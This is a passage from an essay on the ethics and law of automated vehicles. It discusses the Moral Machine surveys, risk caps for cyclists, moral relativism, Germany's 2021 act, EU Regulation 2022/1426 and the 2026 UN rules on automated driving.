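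On the other hand, variety allows experiments. If one fleet gives cyclists 150 centimetres and another 120, we might learn from their records which is better. But injuries are rare. If one fleet injured cyclists at Waymo's rate and the other a third more often, each would have to drive about five billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For injury crashes of all kinds, about 250 million miles each would be enough, slightly less than Waymo has already driven. So we could learn which fleet is safer overall long before we could learn how to share risk. Near misses and measured passing distances would give faster answers, if companies published them.

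Variety also protects against a shared error. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that the remedy is a software update, so the fleet can stay in service. If every robotaxi company used Waymo's software, every robotaxi in the country might have had the same faults at once. (They would also all have received the same repair.)

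This benefit comes mainly from variety in software, not in moral rules. Two makers could both keep at least 120 centimetres from cyclists while using different sensors and separately written code, and a fault in one would not spread to the other. Variety in the rules themselves helps only if the common rule is mistaken. For example, a minimum distance that works for bicycles may be wrong for wide cargo bikes, and if every maker follows it, no fleet will be using a better distance for comparison. This is a reason to review common rules regularly, and perhaps to let makers exceed them.

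### Ethical goal functions

Nick Reed and colleagues proposed a middle course in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021). An "ethical goal function" would define what counts as a good outcome on the road, and each maker would design its cars to score as high as possible on it. Reed told European Scientist that this would let developers optimise for safety under uncertainty and still differentiate their products "according to brand values".

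The proposal starts from the idea that following traffic rules to the letter can be dangerous, because a car may need to mount the kerb or briefly exceed the speed limit to avoid a collision. No legislature can list every such case, but it could state what the car should aim to achieve. Reed and colleagues would first ask the public about such scenarios. Leon Kester, a co-author, suggests that an international body, such as the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, should create the framework with national agencies. Cars would then optimise a function within set boundaries, and the authorities would revise it if the results no longer matched society's goals.

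The difficulty is deciding which parts of the function a brand may change. Smoothness looks harmless, since a gentle ride mainly concerns the people inside. Travel time does not. Suppose the common function fixes the cost of a cyclist's risk at 1 per unit, and each brand chooses its own cost for a second of delay. A car can pass a cyclist now, with a risk of 2, or wait ten seconds and pass with a risk of 1:

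| | Pass now | Wait ten seconds | The car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed brand, 0.05 per second | 2.0 | 1.5 | Waits |
| Sporty brand, 0.15 per second | 2.0 | 2.5 | Passes now |

Both brands give the same weight to the cyclist's safety, but the sporty one exposes the cyclist to twice the risk. Using the same weight for each person's safety across brands therefore does not guarantee equal treatment, because a car's behavior also depends on how much weight it gives to other goals.

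Kester's boundaries could solve this if they include a cap on the risk to each person. A cap of 1.5 would make the sporty car wait too. It would be a common ethical limit that every vehicle must respect, whatever else its maker or owner chooses. Brands could still differ below the cap, and a cyclist might face a risk of 1.4 from one make and 0.6 from another. How much of that difference is acceptable depends on the level of the cap, and a lower cap leaves less room for a sporty brand.

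## Moral disagreement and who may set common limits

People who disagree about morality may also disagree about how high to set a cap on the risk to each person. The largest attempt to measure moral disagreement about self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, the online experiment whose dilemmas Takemoto gave to language models. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened the website in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the choices of more than 2.3 million visitors.

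### The Moral Machine experiment

Visitors judged accidents in sets of 13. In each accident, the car could stay on course and kill one group of characters, or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

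Twelve of the 13 dilemmas came from a pool of about 26 million combinations, with two dilemmas for each of six contrasts: number of lives, species, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the software varied all nine factors at once, the researchers could estimate the average effect of each, a technique called conjoint analysis. They expressed each effect as a difference in the probability of being spared, which was 0.49 for age. Since sparing one group meant killing the other, visitors must have spared the younger characters about three times in four.

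*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest. People preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, the law-abiding over law-breakers, high status over low, fit people over overweight ones, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for staying on course over swerving. Awad and colleagues suggest the first three as building blocks for discussing machine ethics. Nearly half a million visitors also gave details about themselves, and none of the preferences reversed when these visitors were grouped by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

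The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their visitors' preferences were, and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere, and so was its preference for people of high status.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence. It favoured women and fit people more strongly than the others did, and humans over pets less strongly.

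The clusters differ mostly in how strongly they hold a preference, and these differences are easy to overestimate. Awad and colleagues compare the clusters on standardised scores, which measure distance from the average country relative to the usual spread between countries. Suppose people in the average country spare the young 72.5% of the time, and countries typically differ from this by 2.5 percentage points. A cluster at 70% would score a full unit below average and would still favour the young by a wide margin.

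Some differences were related to features of the countries. Visitors from individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger number, and those from collectivist cultures cared less about saving the young. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. Visitors from countries with more income inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

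### Volunteers and forced choices

Participants chose to visit the website, so the sample does not represent any country's population. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and ask governments to hold their own consultations. They defend the data by noting that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the answers partly reflect culture, but it does not show that the percentages are accurate. If visitors everywhere were younger than their compatriots and favoured young characters for that reason, the preference for the young would be too high in every country, and the correlation would remain. Some countries' results also come from very few people, in one case 101.

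Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine website always had to kill one group or the other, so they could not say that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program cars. Of those given only two options, 87.7% would save women over men. When another group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people.

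In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although a car that treats everyone equally still kills somebody. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they made the third option a car that decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

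The reply also used unpublished data from the website. After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 visitors set sliders to show how much each factor should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The midpoint was the most common answer for gender and fitness, which had been weak preferences in the dilemmas. The preferences for saving the young, the many and the law-abiding stayed strong. The only change was in social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the sliders.

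The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have anchored people to those choices. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with only the visitors who had moved the slider in question, but for one of the nine factors, only about a third of visitors had moved it. The methods all indicate that most people don't want a car to weigh gender, fitness or status. Their results for children conflict, so we can't tell from these data whether the public wants cars to put children first.

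"Treat them equally" also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who choose this option want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should have no influence on the decision. Impartiality only rules out using those characteristics, so engineers need another rule as well. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. Three impartial rules lead to different results. Staying on course kills both. Saving the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way. Choosing at random among the three paths gives a one-in-three chance that both die.

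When Paulo and colleagues tested such rules on people, staying on course was more popular than choosing at random. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey, whose participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, even if another action would do more good. On the Moral Machine, however, staying on course was the weakest of the nine preferences. Staying on course may appeal to people mainly once they have decided to ignore who is in the way. The dilemmas Paulo and colleagues used all set one life against one other, so the results don't show that people would stay on course at the cost of several lives.

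### From a preference to a justification

Even a perfect survey would only measure what people prefer. Suppose 70% of a country would have a car spare a doctor over a homeless man. That result would help predict how other people will answer, but it would give the homeless man no reason to accept that his life counts for less. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would conclude that cars should be programmed with it.

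The philosopher Hubert Etienne went further in a 2019 seminar. The abstract, the University of Oxford's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, calls the whole approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation". Etienne also sees a danger to democracy in computational social choice, which uses algorithms to combine many people's recorded preferences into one decision. In a democratic debate, people have to give reasons and may change their minds when they hear better ones, whereas 13 clicks record only their initial preferences. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues more narrowly that dilemmas are the wrong tool for validating a vehicle's algorithm, and that engineers who use them as a benchmark misunderstand what philosophers' thought experiments are for.

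The preferences may also depend on the laws they are supposed to guide. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, found evidence that the presence of law can influence people's moral judgement of a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people. If so, enacting a rule may increase public support for it, whether or not it was popular beforehand.

Awad and colleagues never proposed programming cars to follow their survey results directly. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but they argue that even perfect rules from ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected them and refused the cars. This is a good reason to find out which rules people cannot tolerate, but a weaker reason to adopt the rules they like best, since people can live with many rules that are not their favourite. Kirchmair also thinks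 it would be a mistake to ignore such surveys, because public morality is partly what ordinary people believe. But Kirchmair adds that a simple survey can miss what puzzled Foot and Thomson, which is that people accept sacrificing one person to save five in some cases and not in others.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, says that people who dismiss trolley dilemmas as rare are missing the point, because the dilemmas stand for everyday trade-offs, such as where a car drives within its lane. A natural next step is to ask about those everyday cases directly.

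Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. They then showed a video in which a car carrying a passenger who has to reach an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty.

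Some experts distinguished what the car would do from what it should do. Those who expected it to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one expert, the only specialist in law, said that it *should* stay behind. Several others said it should cross the lines and pass, arguing that a long wait could disrupt traffic and that a car close behind could stress the cyclist.

The experts agreed on more than these answers suggest. They all treated safety as most important, but one thought that staying behind was safer and another thought it would cause dangerous disruption. Measurements could help settle this disagreement because it is about what will happen. Some other differences came from assumptions about the law. An expert from Britain said that drivers there may overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph, and so expected the car to pass. Another expert remarked that Dutch and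 American cyclists behave differently at pedestrian crossings although both want to avoid harm. On this view, they differ in custom rather than moral belief.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first, the car may act pragmatically if safety is fully maintained, and it should obey the law by default but may depart from it within limits for a more important value. Most people could probably accept these guidelines, partly because they leave open how much risk is acceptable. Some risk is unavoidable, since, as one of the experts pointed out, a car allowed no risk at all would never move. But two people who both put safety first could disagree widely about how much extra risk to an oncoming driver is acceptable to end a cyclist's discomfort.

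The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks and then through referrals. Nobody took part as an ordinary cyclist. *Goodness behind a wheel* cites several writers who would combine expert judgement with the intuitions of ordinary people. That would help, as long as the people consulted include those who bear the risk.

### What disagreement proves

Moral relativism is a claim about morality itself, distinct from the fact that people disagree about what cars should do. *The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler, 2021) defines the version most relevant here as the view that a society's moral beliefs determine what is right or wrong for its members. The opposing view, universalism, holds that a single true morality applies to everyone. In Pölzler's example, a car can kill either a boy crossing against the signal or an adult crossing legally. If most people in one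 society would spare the boy and most in another would spare the adult, a relativist says that both societies are right by their own standards, while a universalist says that at least one is mistaken.

The best-known argument for relativism starts from moral disagreement between whole cultures. It seems implausible that so many people are wrong, so the better explanation is that each culture has its own moral truth. Pölzler takes this argument seriously but says its defenders still have to show that the disagreement is really moral and does not come from different beliefs about the facts. They also have to rule out bias and poor reasoning as explanations, and explain why relativism is more plausible than nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths.

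Studies of self-driving cars rarely meet the first requirement. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that Japanese respondents preferred protecting pedestrians much more strongly than British respondents did. Communitarian values may explain this, but so may lower car ownership in Japan or Japanese news coverage of accidents involving elderly drivers. If Japanese respondents protect pedestrians because they are more often pedestrians themselves, the two groups may not differ in their moral standards.

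Relativism would also not require anyone to leave other societies alone. Pölzler notes that tolerance is a separate principle, which a universalist can accept and a relativist can reject. If most people in a society believed they should impose their rules on their neighbours, they would be right to do so by a relativist's standard. Relativism makes public opinion more important, because an accurate survey of a society's moral beliefs would measure what is right there. It also has the unwelcome consequence that the homeless man's complaint in the earlier example would be false by definition if most of his society thought his life mattered less.

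People can also rank several outcomes differently and still accept the same limit. Suppose three people rank four rules for a car:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Least total harm | Equal risk | Protect the worst-off | Favour high status |
| Ben | Equal risk | Protect the worst-off | Least total harm | Favour high status |
| Chloe | Protect the worst-off | Least total harm | Equal risk | Favour high status |

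Ana, Ben and Chloe cannot settle on one rule by majority vote. Ana and Chloe prefer least total harm to equal risk, Ana and Ben prefer equal risk to protecting the worst-off, and Ben and Chloe prefer protecting the worst-off to least total harm, so each of these rules loses to another. But all three people would forbid cars to favour people of high status, though perhaps for different reasons. Ana may think that status has nothing to do with how badly a crash hurts someone, while Ben may think that favouring status offends human dignity. John Rawls called such agreement from different starting points an overlapping consensus.

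In practice, people agree less completely. In Bigman and Gray's second study, about 15% of people did not choose to ignore status. A limit on using age would have less support, and Americans were almost evenly divided over law-breaking pedestrians. So the method works best for excluding rules that hardly anyone would defend in public.

### Adapting cars to each country

Carmakers sell to countries with different moral views, and people who study those views disagree about whether cars should be adjusted to match them. CleanTechnica's *The Moral & Ethical Considerations Of Self-Driving Vehicles* repeats an exchange from *The New Yorker*. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's designers, leaned towards adjusting cars to each country, because exported algorithms might otherwise look like a form of moral colonialism. Udo Di Fabio, the former constitutional judge who chaired Germany's ethics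 commission on automated driving, worried about letting autocratic governments alter the code. He imagined China wanting cars to favour people with a higher rank in its social-credit system, which scores citizens on their behaviour.

Shariff's argument is strongest for customs that help people predict one another, such as who yields at a crossing. Programming a car to keep German driving habits in Jakarta would be dangerous as well as arrogant. A country may also reasonably accept slower traffic in exchange for safer streets. But the argument depends on respect for what people in a country value, and their government's demands may have little connection to those values. Adapting to a bias can be a mistake even when the public shares it. Visitors from unequal countries treated high-status characters better in the dilemmas, but visitors in general asked for equal treatment when they could set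 a slider.

Di Fabio's example is technically remote. Kirchmair calls the ability to tell people apart by age, profession or origin in a crash a distant dream, "or rather—nightmare", and current sensing software makes much simpler mistakes. Still, a government with a database of faces might not have to wait for cars that can guess people's status. The fear of such rankings is a good reason to forbid them everywhere, and for companies to refuse to build them. It is not a reason to stop a country from asking for more room around its cyclists, so Shariff and Di Fabio could both be right about different parts of the software.

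### The argument for public authority

Neither of them says who should have the final word within a country. Kirchmair thinks it has to be the law. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument is:

1. The rules inside a car can expose people to a risk of death that they never agreed to.
2. Companies and private individuals have no standing to decide who bears that risk, except in an emergency when their own lives are at stake.
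3. The state has a duty to protect life.
4. The state must therefore set the rules by law.

A critic of the premise about consent could say that everyone who uses the roads accepts some risk and benefits in return. Kirchmair comes close to this view elsewhere, describing road users as a "hazard community" whose members face similar dangers. The critic could add that pedestrians are better off if driverless cars injure fewer of them than human drivers do.

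But a child walking to school has not agreed to anything and can hardly avoid roads. Even if the total risk is lower, the company might easily have lowered it further. The critic is right that a company can't need every pedestrian's consent, since then nobody could ever drive. But in ordinary traffic, pedestrians can help change the public rules by voting, and they have no such influence over a company's private settings.

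The claim about companies is too strong. Carmakers already choose the weight of a car and the shape of its bonnet, which both affect whether a pedestrian survives, and few people deny their right to do so. Carmakers also know their own sensors and brakes better than any legislature does. If companies could make no choice that alters a stranger's chance of death, their engineers could not set a following distance. However, carmakers choose weights and bonnets within public safety standards. The objection therefore shows that companies may decide a good deal within limits, but not that they may set those limits.

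Kirchmair bases the state's duty to protect life on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state need not ban traffic merely because it is dangerous, but it must take reasonable precautions, such as limiting drivers' blood alcohol. In countries that have not joined the convention, the duty needs another legal or moral basis.

A more serious objection is that a state which prescribes a rule for fatal crashes may itself be deciding who dies. Kirchmair accepts this but denies that the state can avoid it. If the state requires cars to protect the larger group, it shares responsibility for deaths in the smaller one. If it forbids cars from doing so, it lets more people die. If it sets no rule, it leaves the decision to private actors. Each of these choices needs a justification, including the choice to set no rule.

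The conclusion is open to the objection that it is state paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. As with Millar's medical analogy, the objection is fair when a rule stops passengers from accepting extra risk themselves, but not when it stops them from shifting risk to a cyclist.

A law could also impose the same error on every car. Suppose ten fleets of equal size share the roads, and a mistaken rule would cause 30 extra injuries a year if every car followed it. If each maker has a one-in-five chance of adopting the rule, the average is six extra injuries a year, the same as if the state has a one-in-five chance of imposing it on everyone. But the mandate makes the result more extreme, with either no extra injuries or 30. It also leaves no other fleet for comparison, so the mistake may last longer. A careful authority may be less likely to make the mistake, but one under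 pressure from lobbyists may be more likely to.

Finally, the conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The state can protect life with a blood-alcohol limit without telling drivers how to steer. If the state has to protect people, it must ensure they have enough protection, but it may be able to do that without writing every rule the car follows.

### Four degrees of uniformity

A state could make cars uniform to different degrees. The table applies four of them to a car that is passing a cyclist:

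| Degree | What the maker may do |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure only | Choose any passing distance, if it publishes what its cars do |
| A few prohibitions | Choose any distance, but not vary it with the cyclist's age or status |
| A minimum of protection | Choose any path that keeps the cyclist's risk below a set level |
| One algorithm for all | Follow the state's formula for weighing the cyclist, the passenger and everyone else |

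People who fear a mistaken or oppressive state support disclosure. It leaves makers free to experiment and lets researchers compare the results. A learned policy may have no written distance to disclose, so the maker would have to publish measurements of how its cars drive. But information mainly helps people who have a choice. A passenger can read the figures and take another company's car, while a cyclist cannot choose which car comes up behind. Disclosure alone therefore does little to answer the complaint about consent. The stricter degrees still need disclosure, since inspectors can't enforce a limit on behaviour they know nothing about.

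A few prohibitions would gain the most support from overlapping agreement. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, with 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers age, gender and status. A ban on ranking people would also answer Di Fabio's fear, provided the government in question accepted it. But prohibitions specify only how not to decide, a weakness that Paulo and colleagues identified in impartiality. For example, a car that passed every cyclist, young or old, at 30 centimetres would break no prohibition in the table.

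The required minimum fits the argument for public authority best. It protects people who never agreed to the risk and leaves companies to decide the rest, much as the alcohol limit does for drivers. Countries could set different levels, as Shariff might want, and makers could do better than the law required. The minimum has to be a number because, as Kirchmair writes, "we have to put numbers in the law" if the law is to govern software. People will disagree about which number, but that is easier to settle than a disagreement about whether children matter more, because people who want 90 centimetres and people who want 150 can compromise on 120.

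A minimum standard gives no guidance when serious harm is unavoidable, because every path would break it. The case for giving all cars the same algorithm is strongest in these situations. Gogoll and Müller's argument supports a shared algorithm, because a common rule stops owners from making everyone less safe by protecting themselves. Kirchmair argues that people who did not know whether they would be in the larger or the smaller group would want cars to protect the larger, and that more people would die over time if cars chose at random. A common rule would also treat people the same regardless of which make of car they encountered.

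For ordinary driving, though, most of the objections apply to using a single algorithm. Ana, Ben and Chloe could not agree on one by voting, an error in it would affect every car, and an autocratic government could use it to apply a ranking of citizens to all of them. A state could limit the common algorithm to cases in which no path meets the minimum. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, because people still disagree about sacrificing a few to save more. According to Kirchmair, Germany's ethics commission strictly prohibited distinctions based on personal features, but its experts openly disagreed about when a car may redirect danger to reduce the number of deaths.

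## The ethical limits in law

The German transport minister set up the commission in 2016, and its 2017 report became the basis of the Autonomous Driving Act. The act, which took effect in July 2021, was the world's first attempt to comprehensively regulate driverless cars on public roads. It includes rules that the commission's members agreed on but omits the one they disagreed on.

### The German commission and the 2021 act

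Under the commission's rules, as Kirchmair reports them, human life comes before animals and property. When an accident is unavoidable, a car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Rule 9 also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means accepting one person's death in order to save others. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

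To support the rule's ban, the commission cited a judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about hijacked planes, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others turns them into mere instruments. To support its permission, the commission pointed out that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, even the people it later kills had an interest in it beforehand. This argument is close to Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting and has the same weakness, because people who mostly walk and people who mostly ride do not gain equally.

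The members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They admitted that they disagreed, but thought a car might be allowed to limit the harm among people who are already in danger. Suppose a car that cannot stop is heading for three people. Steering so that it hits only one of them might be permissible, but steering onto the pavement and killing a bystander would not be. A cyclist in the next lane is harder to classify, because she is part of the traffic but is safe until the car swerves.

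The 2021 act left this question out. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it has to give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid harming one person or another, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. The section neither forbids offsetting nor requires cars to protect the larger group. In response to the Mercedes-Benz statement, a decree of June 2022 added a "Mercedes rule", which forbids a car to put the safety of people outside it below that of its occupants.

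Kirchmair criticizes the act for leaving the hardest decision to carmakers. A carmaker that obeys all these rules can program its cars to hit one person instead of five, or five instead of one. Kirchmair finds the reluctance to decide understandable in a country with Germany's history and a constitution that makes human dignity inviolable, but thinks it makes the act a poor model for other countries.

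Kirchmair thinks the European Convention on Human Rights neither requires nor forbids software that protects the larger group. The hijacked plane is a misleading comparison, because shooting it down means killing the passengers deliberately, whereas a car's software usually compares chances of avoiding harm. Kirchmair also cites the *Finogenov* case, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of gas to end a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre. The gas endangered the hostages, but they had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. This weakens the comparison a good deal, because a swerving car does nothing to help the bystander it hits.

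The commission's Rule 8 can be used to defend the act. Under this rule, a genuine choice between lives depends on the actual situation, so no general program for such choices can be ethically unquestionable. In 2020, experts appointed by the European Commission similarly declined to give a solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help find solutions. These are good reasons to expect any rule to be imperfect, but they do not justify letting the manufacturer choose it.

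### The European clauses

The EU has had similar limits since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation governs type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before the maker may sell it, and it applies directly in every member state. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Annex II lists what the ADS has to do, and five of its clauses affect whom the car protects:

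- Clause 1.1.2(d), on ordinary driving, requires the ADS to adapt to safety risks and "give the highest priority to the protection of human life".
- Clause 2.1.1, on emergencies, requires it to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise risks to occupants and other road users.
- Clause 2.1.1.1 forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when some risk to human life is unavoidable.
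- Clause 2.1.1.2 forbids makers to subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to the protection of people inside.
- Clause 2.1.2 provides that the avoidance strategy "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account.

Taken literally, the first of these would forbid the car to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk. It would also rule out a planner like the Munich one, which weighs risk against comfort and travel time. The Commission can hardly have meant that, because the neighbouring clause requires the car to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. The sensible reading is that life outranks property and convenience when they seriously conflict. This reading doesn't settle how small a risk must be before convenience can be weighed against it.

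The regulation also sets a general limit on risk. A risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable situation. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 40 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and driverless cars covering the same distance injure 10 occupants and 30 cyclists. The driverless cars would seem to pass because total injuries fall from 60 to 40, even though injuries to cyclists rise by half.

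Annex III of EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires makers to show no overall increase in risk in each safety-relevant scenario as well as in total (reproduced in Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*). A maker whose cars injured more cyclists at junctions could not offset this with safer motorway driving. But when a car passes a cyclist with oncoming traffic, the oncoming driver is part of the same scenario. If the maker may add their risks together, a lower risk to the driver could still offset a higher risk to the cyclist.

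The clauses have so far applied only to small fleets, because the EU allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each fully automated model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that cap, first for automated parking. The amendment, included in the version consolidated on 24 March 2026, changed some definitions and added technical rules for parking but left Annex II unchanged.

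The parking rules are stricter about collisions. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it has to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. This is realistic at low speed, because a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 30 km/h in about nine metres. However, the tests use the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the maker specifies what that is. If a maker chose a standing three-year-old, the tests might never show how the car responds to a crawling toddler.

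### Three test cases

The cases below apply the emergency clauses to particular choices to show how much the clauses settle. In each case, the car cannot stop in time and has only two possible paths.

| Case | What the clauses rule out | What the maker can still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person against three | Nothing clearly | Whether to count people |
| A child against an adult | Extra weight for the child's age | How to break the tie, and perhaps whether to allow for the child's frailty |
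| An occupant against a pedestrian | Putting the occupant first | Equal treatment, or putting the pedestrian first |

In the first case, counting people does not seem to break the ban on weighting, because belonging to the larger group is not a characteristic of a person. But it is unclear whether the duty to minimise risks *requires* counting. Suppose that staying in lane and braking gives each of the three people a 40% chance of dying, while swerving gives the one person a 90% chance. Swerving lowers the expected number of deaths from 1.2 to 0.9 but raises the highest individual risk from 40% to 90%. A maker that minimised expected deaths and a maker that minimised the highest individual risk could each argue that it had complied.

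Kirchmair also concludes that the answer depends on how one interprets clause 2.1.1. Countries could interpret it differently, since most German legal scholars think human dignity rules out offsetting some lives against others, and many other constitutions do not guarantee dignity as explicitly as Germany's does. The regulation leaves member states free to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in their traffic, so a country might be able to add a clearer rule.

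In the second case, the ban covers age if "personal characteristics" means what the German commission meant by personal features. The car would then be barred from sparing the child because she has more years to live. But a child may be more likely than an adult to die in the same collision. If the planner estimates a 60% risk for the child and 50% for the adult, it will hit the adult even though it counts both deaths equally. The maker could say the planner only predicted injuries. The adult's family could reply that the car chose to hit him because of his age.

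The clause on vulnerability seems to support the maker, while the ban on "any" weighting seems to support the family. Two details favour the family. First, the ban is worded as "shall not", while the vulnerability clause is only a "should". Second, the regulation elsewhere uses "vulnerable road users" to mean pedestrians, cyclists and the like. On this reading, vulnerability depends on how someone is travelling, and a planner can allow for a cyclist's lack of a protective car body without estimating her age. The Munich planner does this, so it would comply.

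This reading doesn't fully remove the conflict. The regulation requires an ADS to detect wheelchair users, and using a wheelchair is a way of travelling that also reveals something about a person's body. A planner that allowed for a wheelchair user's slower escape would be responding to both the way of travelling and the physical trait. But the ban applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable, so it doesn't prevent a car from slowing down near a school or giving a child on the kerb extra room because children are more likely to run out.

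The third case has the clearest answer. A maker may not program a car to save its occupants first, which is what the Mercedes-Benz statement had proposed. But the clause does not forbid programming a car to put the pedestrian first. On Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob, a setting of 0.6 for the passenger would break the rule, but 0.4 would not. EU law therefore seems to allow Nyholm's compromise, in which owners may choose to be more altruistic than the law requires.

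A maker might argue that counting an occupant 1.2 times as much as a pedestrian does not "subordinate" anyone, since the car would still swerve when the pedestrian's risk was much higher. This reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose, but the regulation sets no numerical limit that would rule it out. The clause also appears in the part of Annex II on emergencies. In ordinary driving, the duty is to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users, so a maker that moved its cars ten centimetres closer to every cyclist for its passengers' benefit might not be breaking the occupant rule.

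### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for two instruments on automated driving that share a technical core. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 international agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 one. Both cover SAE Level 3 vehicles as well as driverless ones.

Regulation 185 will be binding in the countries that apply it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary written before the vote, lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among the parties to the 1958 agreement, which recognise one another's approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the parties on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. If it does take effect, a country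 can still give notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

GTR 26 is a template for the larger group of countries in the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada. It does not bind manufacturers by itself. Each country decides how much of it to write into national law, and a country that decides it cannot adopt the regulation has to explain why in writing.

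Both instruments are built around the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. For example, the maker might claim that the ADS creates no unreasonable risk when it passes cyclists, and argue that it keeps the distance a good driver would keep in all the conditions it was designed for. The evidence would come from simulations, track tests and driving on public roads. An authority or a designated assessor then examines the case. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and later monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

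Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after sale and report safety problems to the authorities. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

The benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver. A summary of a proposed change to the draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes this as a general concept. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine what such a driver would do, taking national differences into account, and no method is considered better than the others. One manufacturer could therefore use a statistical model of attentive drivers and another a set of rules about reaction times, and they could arrive at different passing distances.

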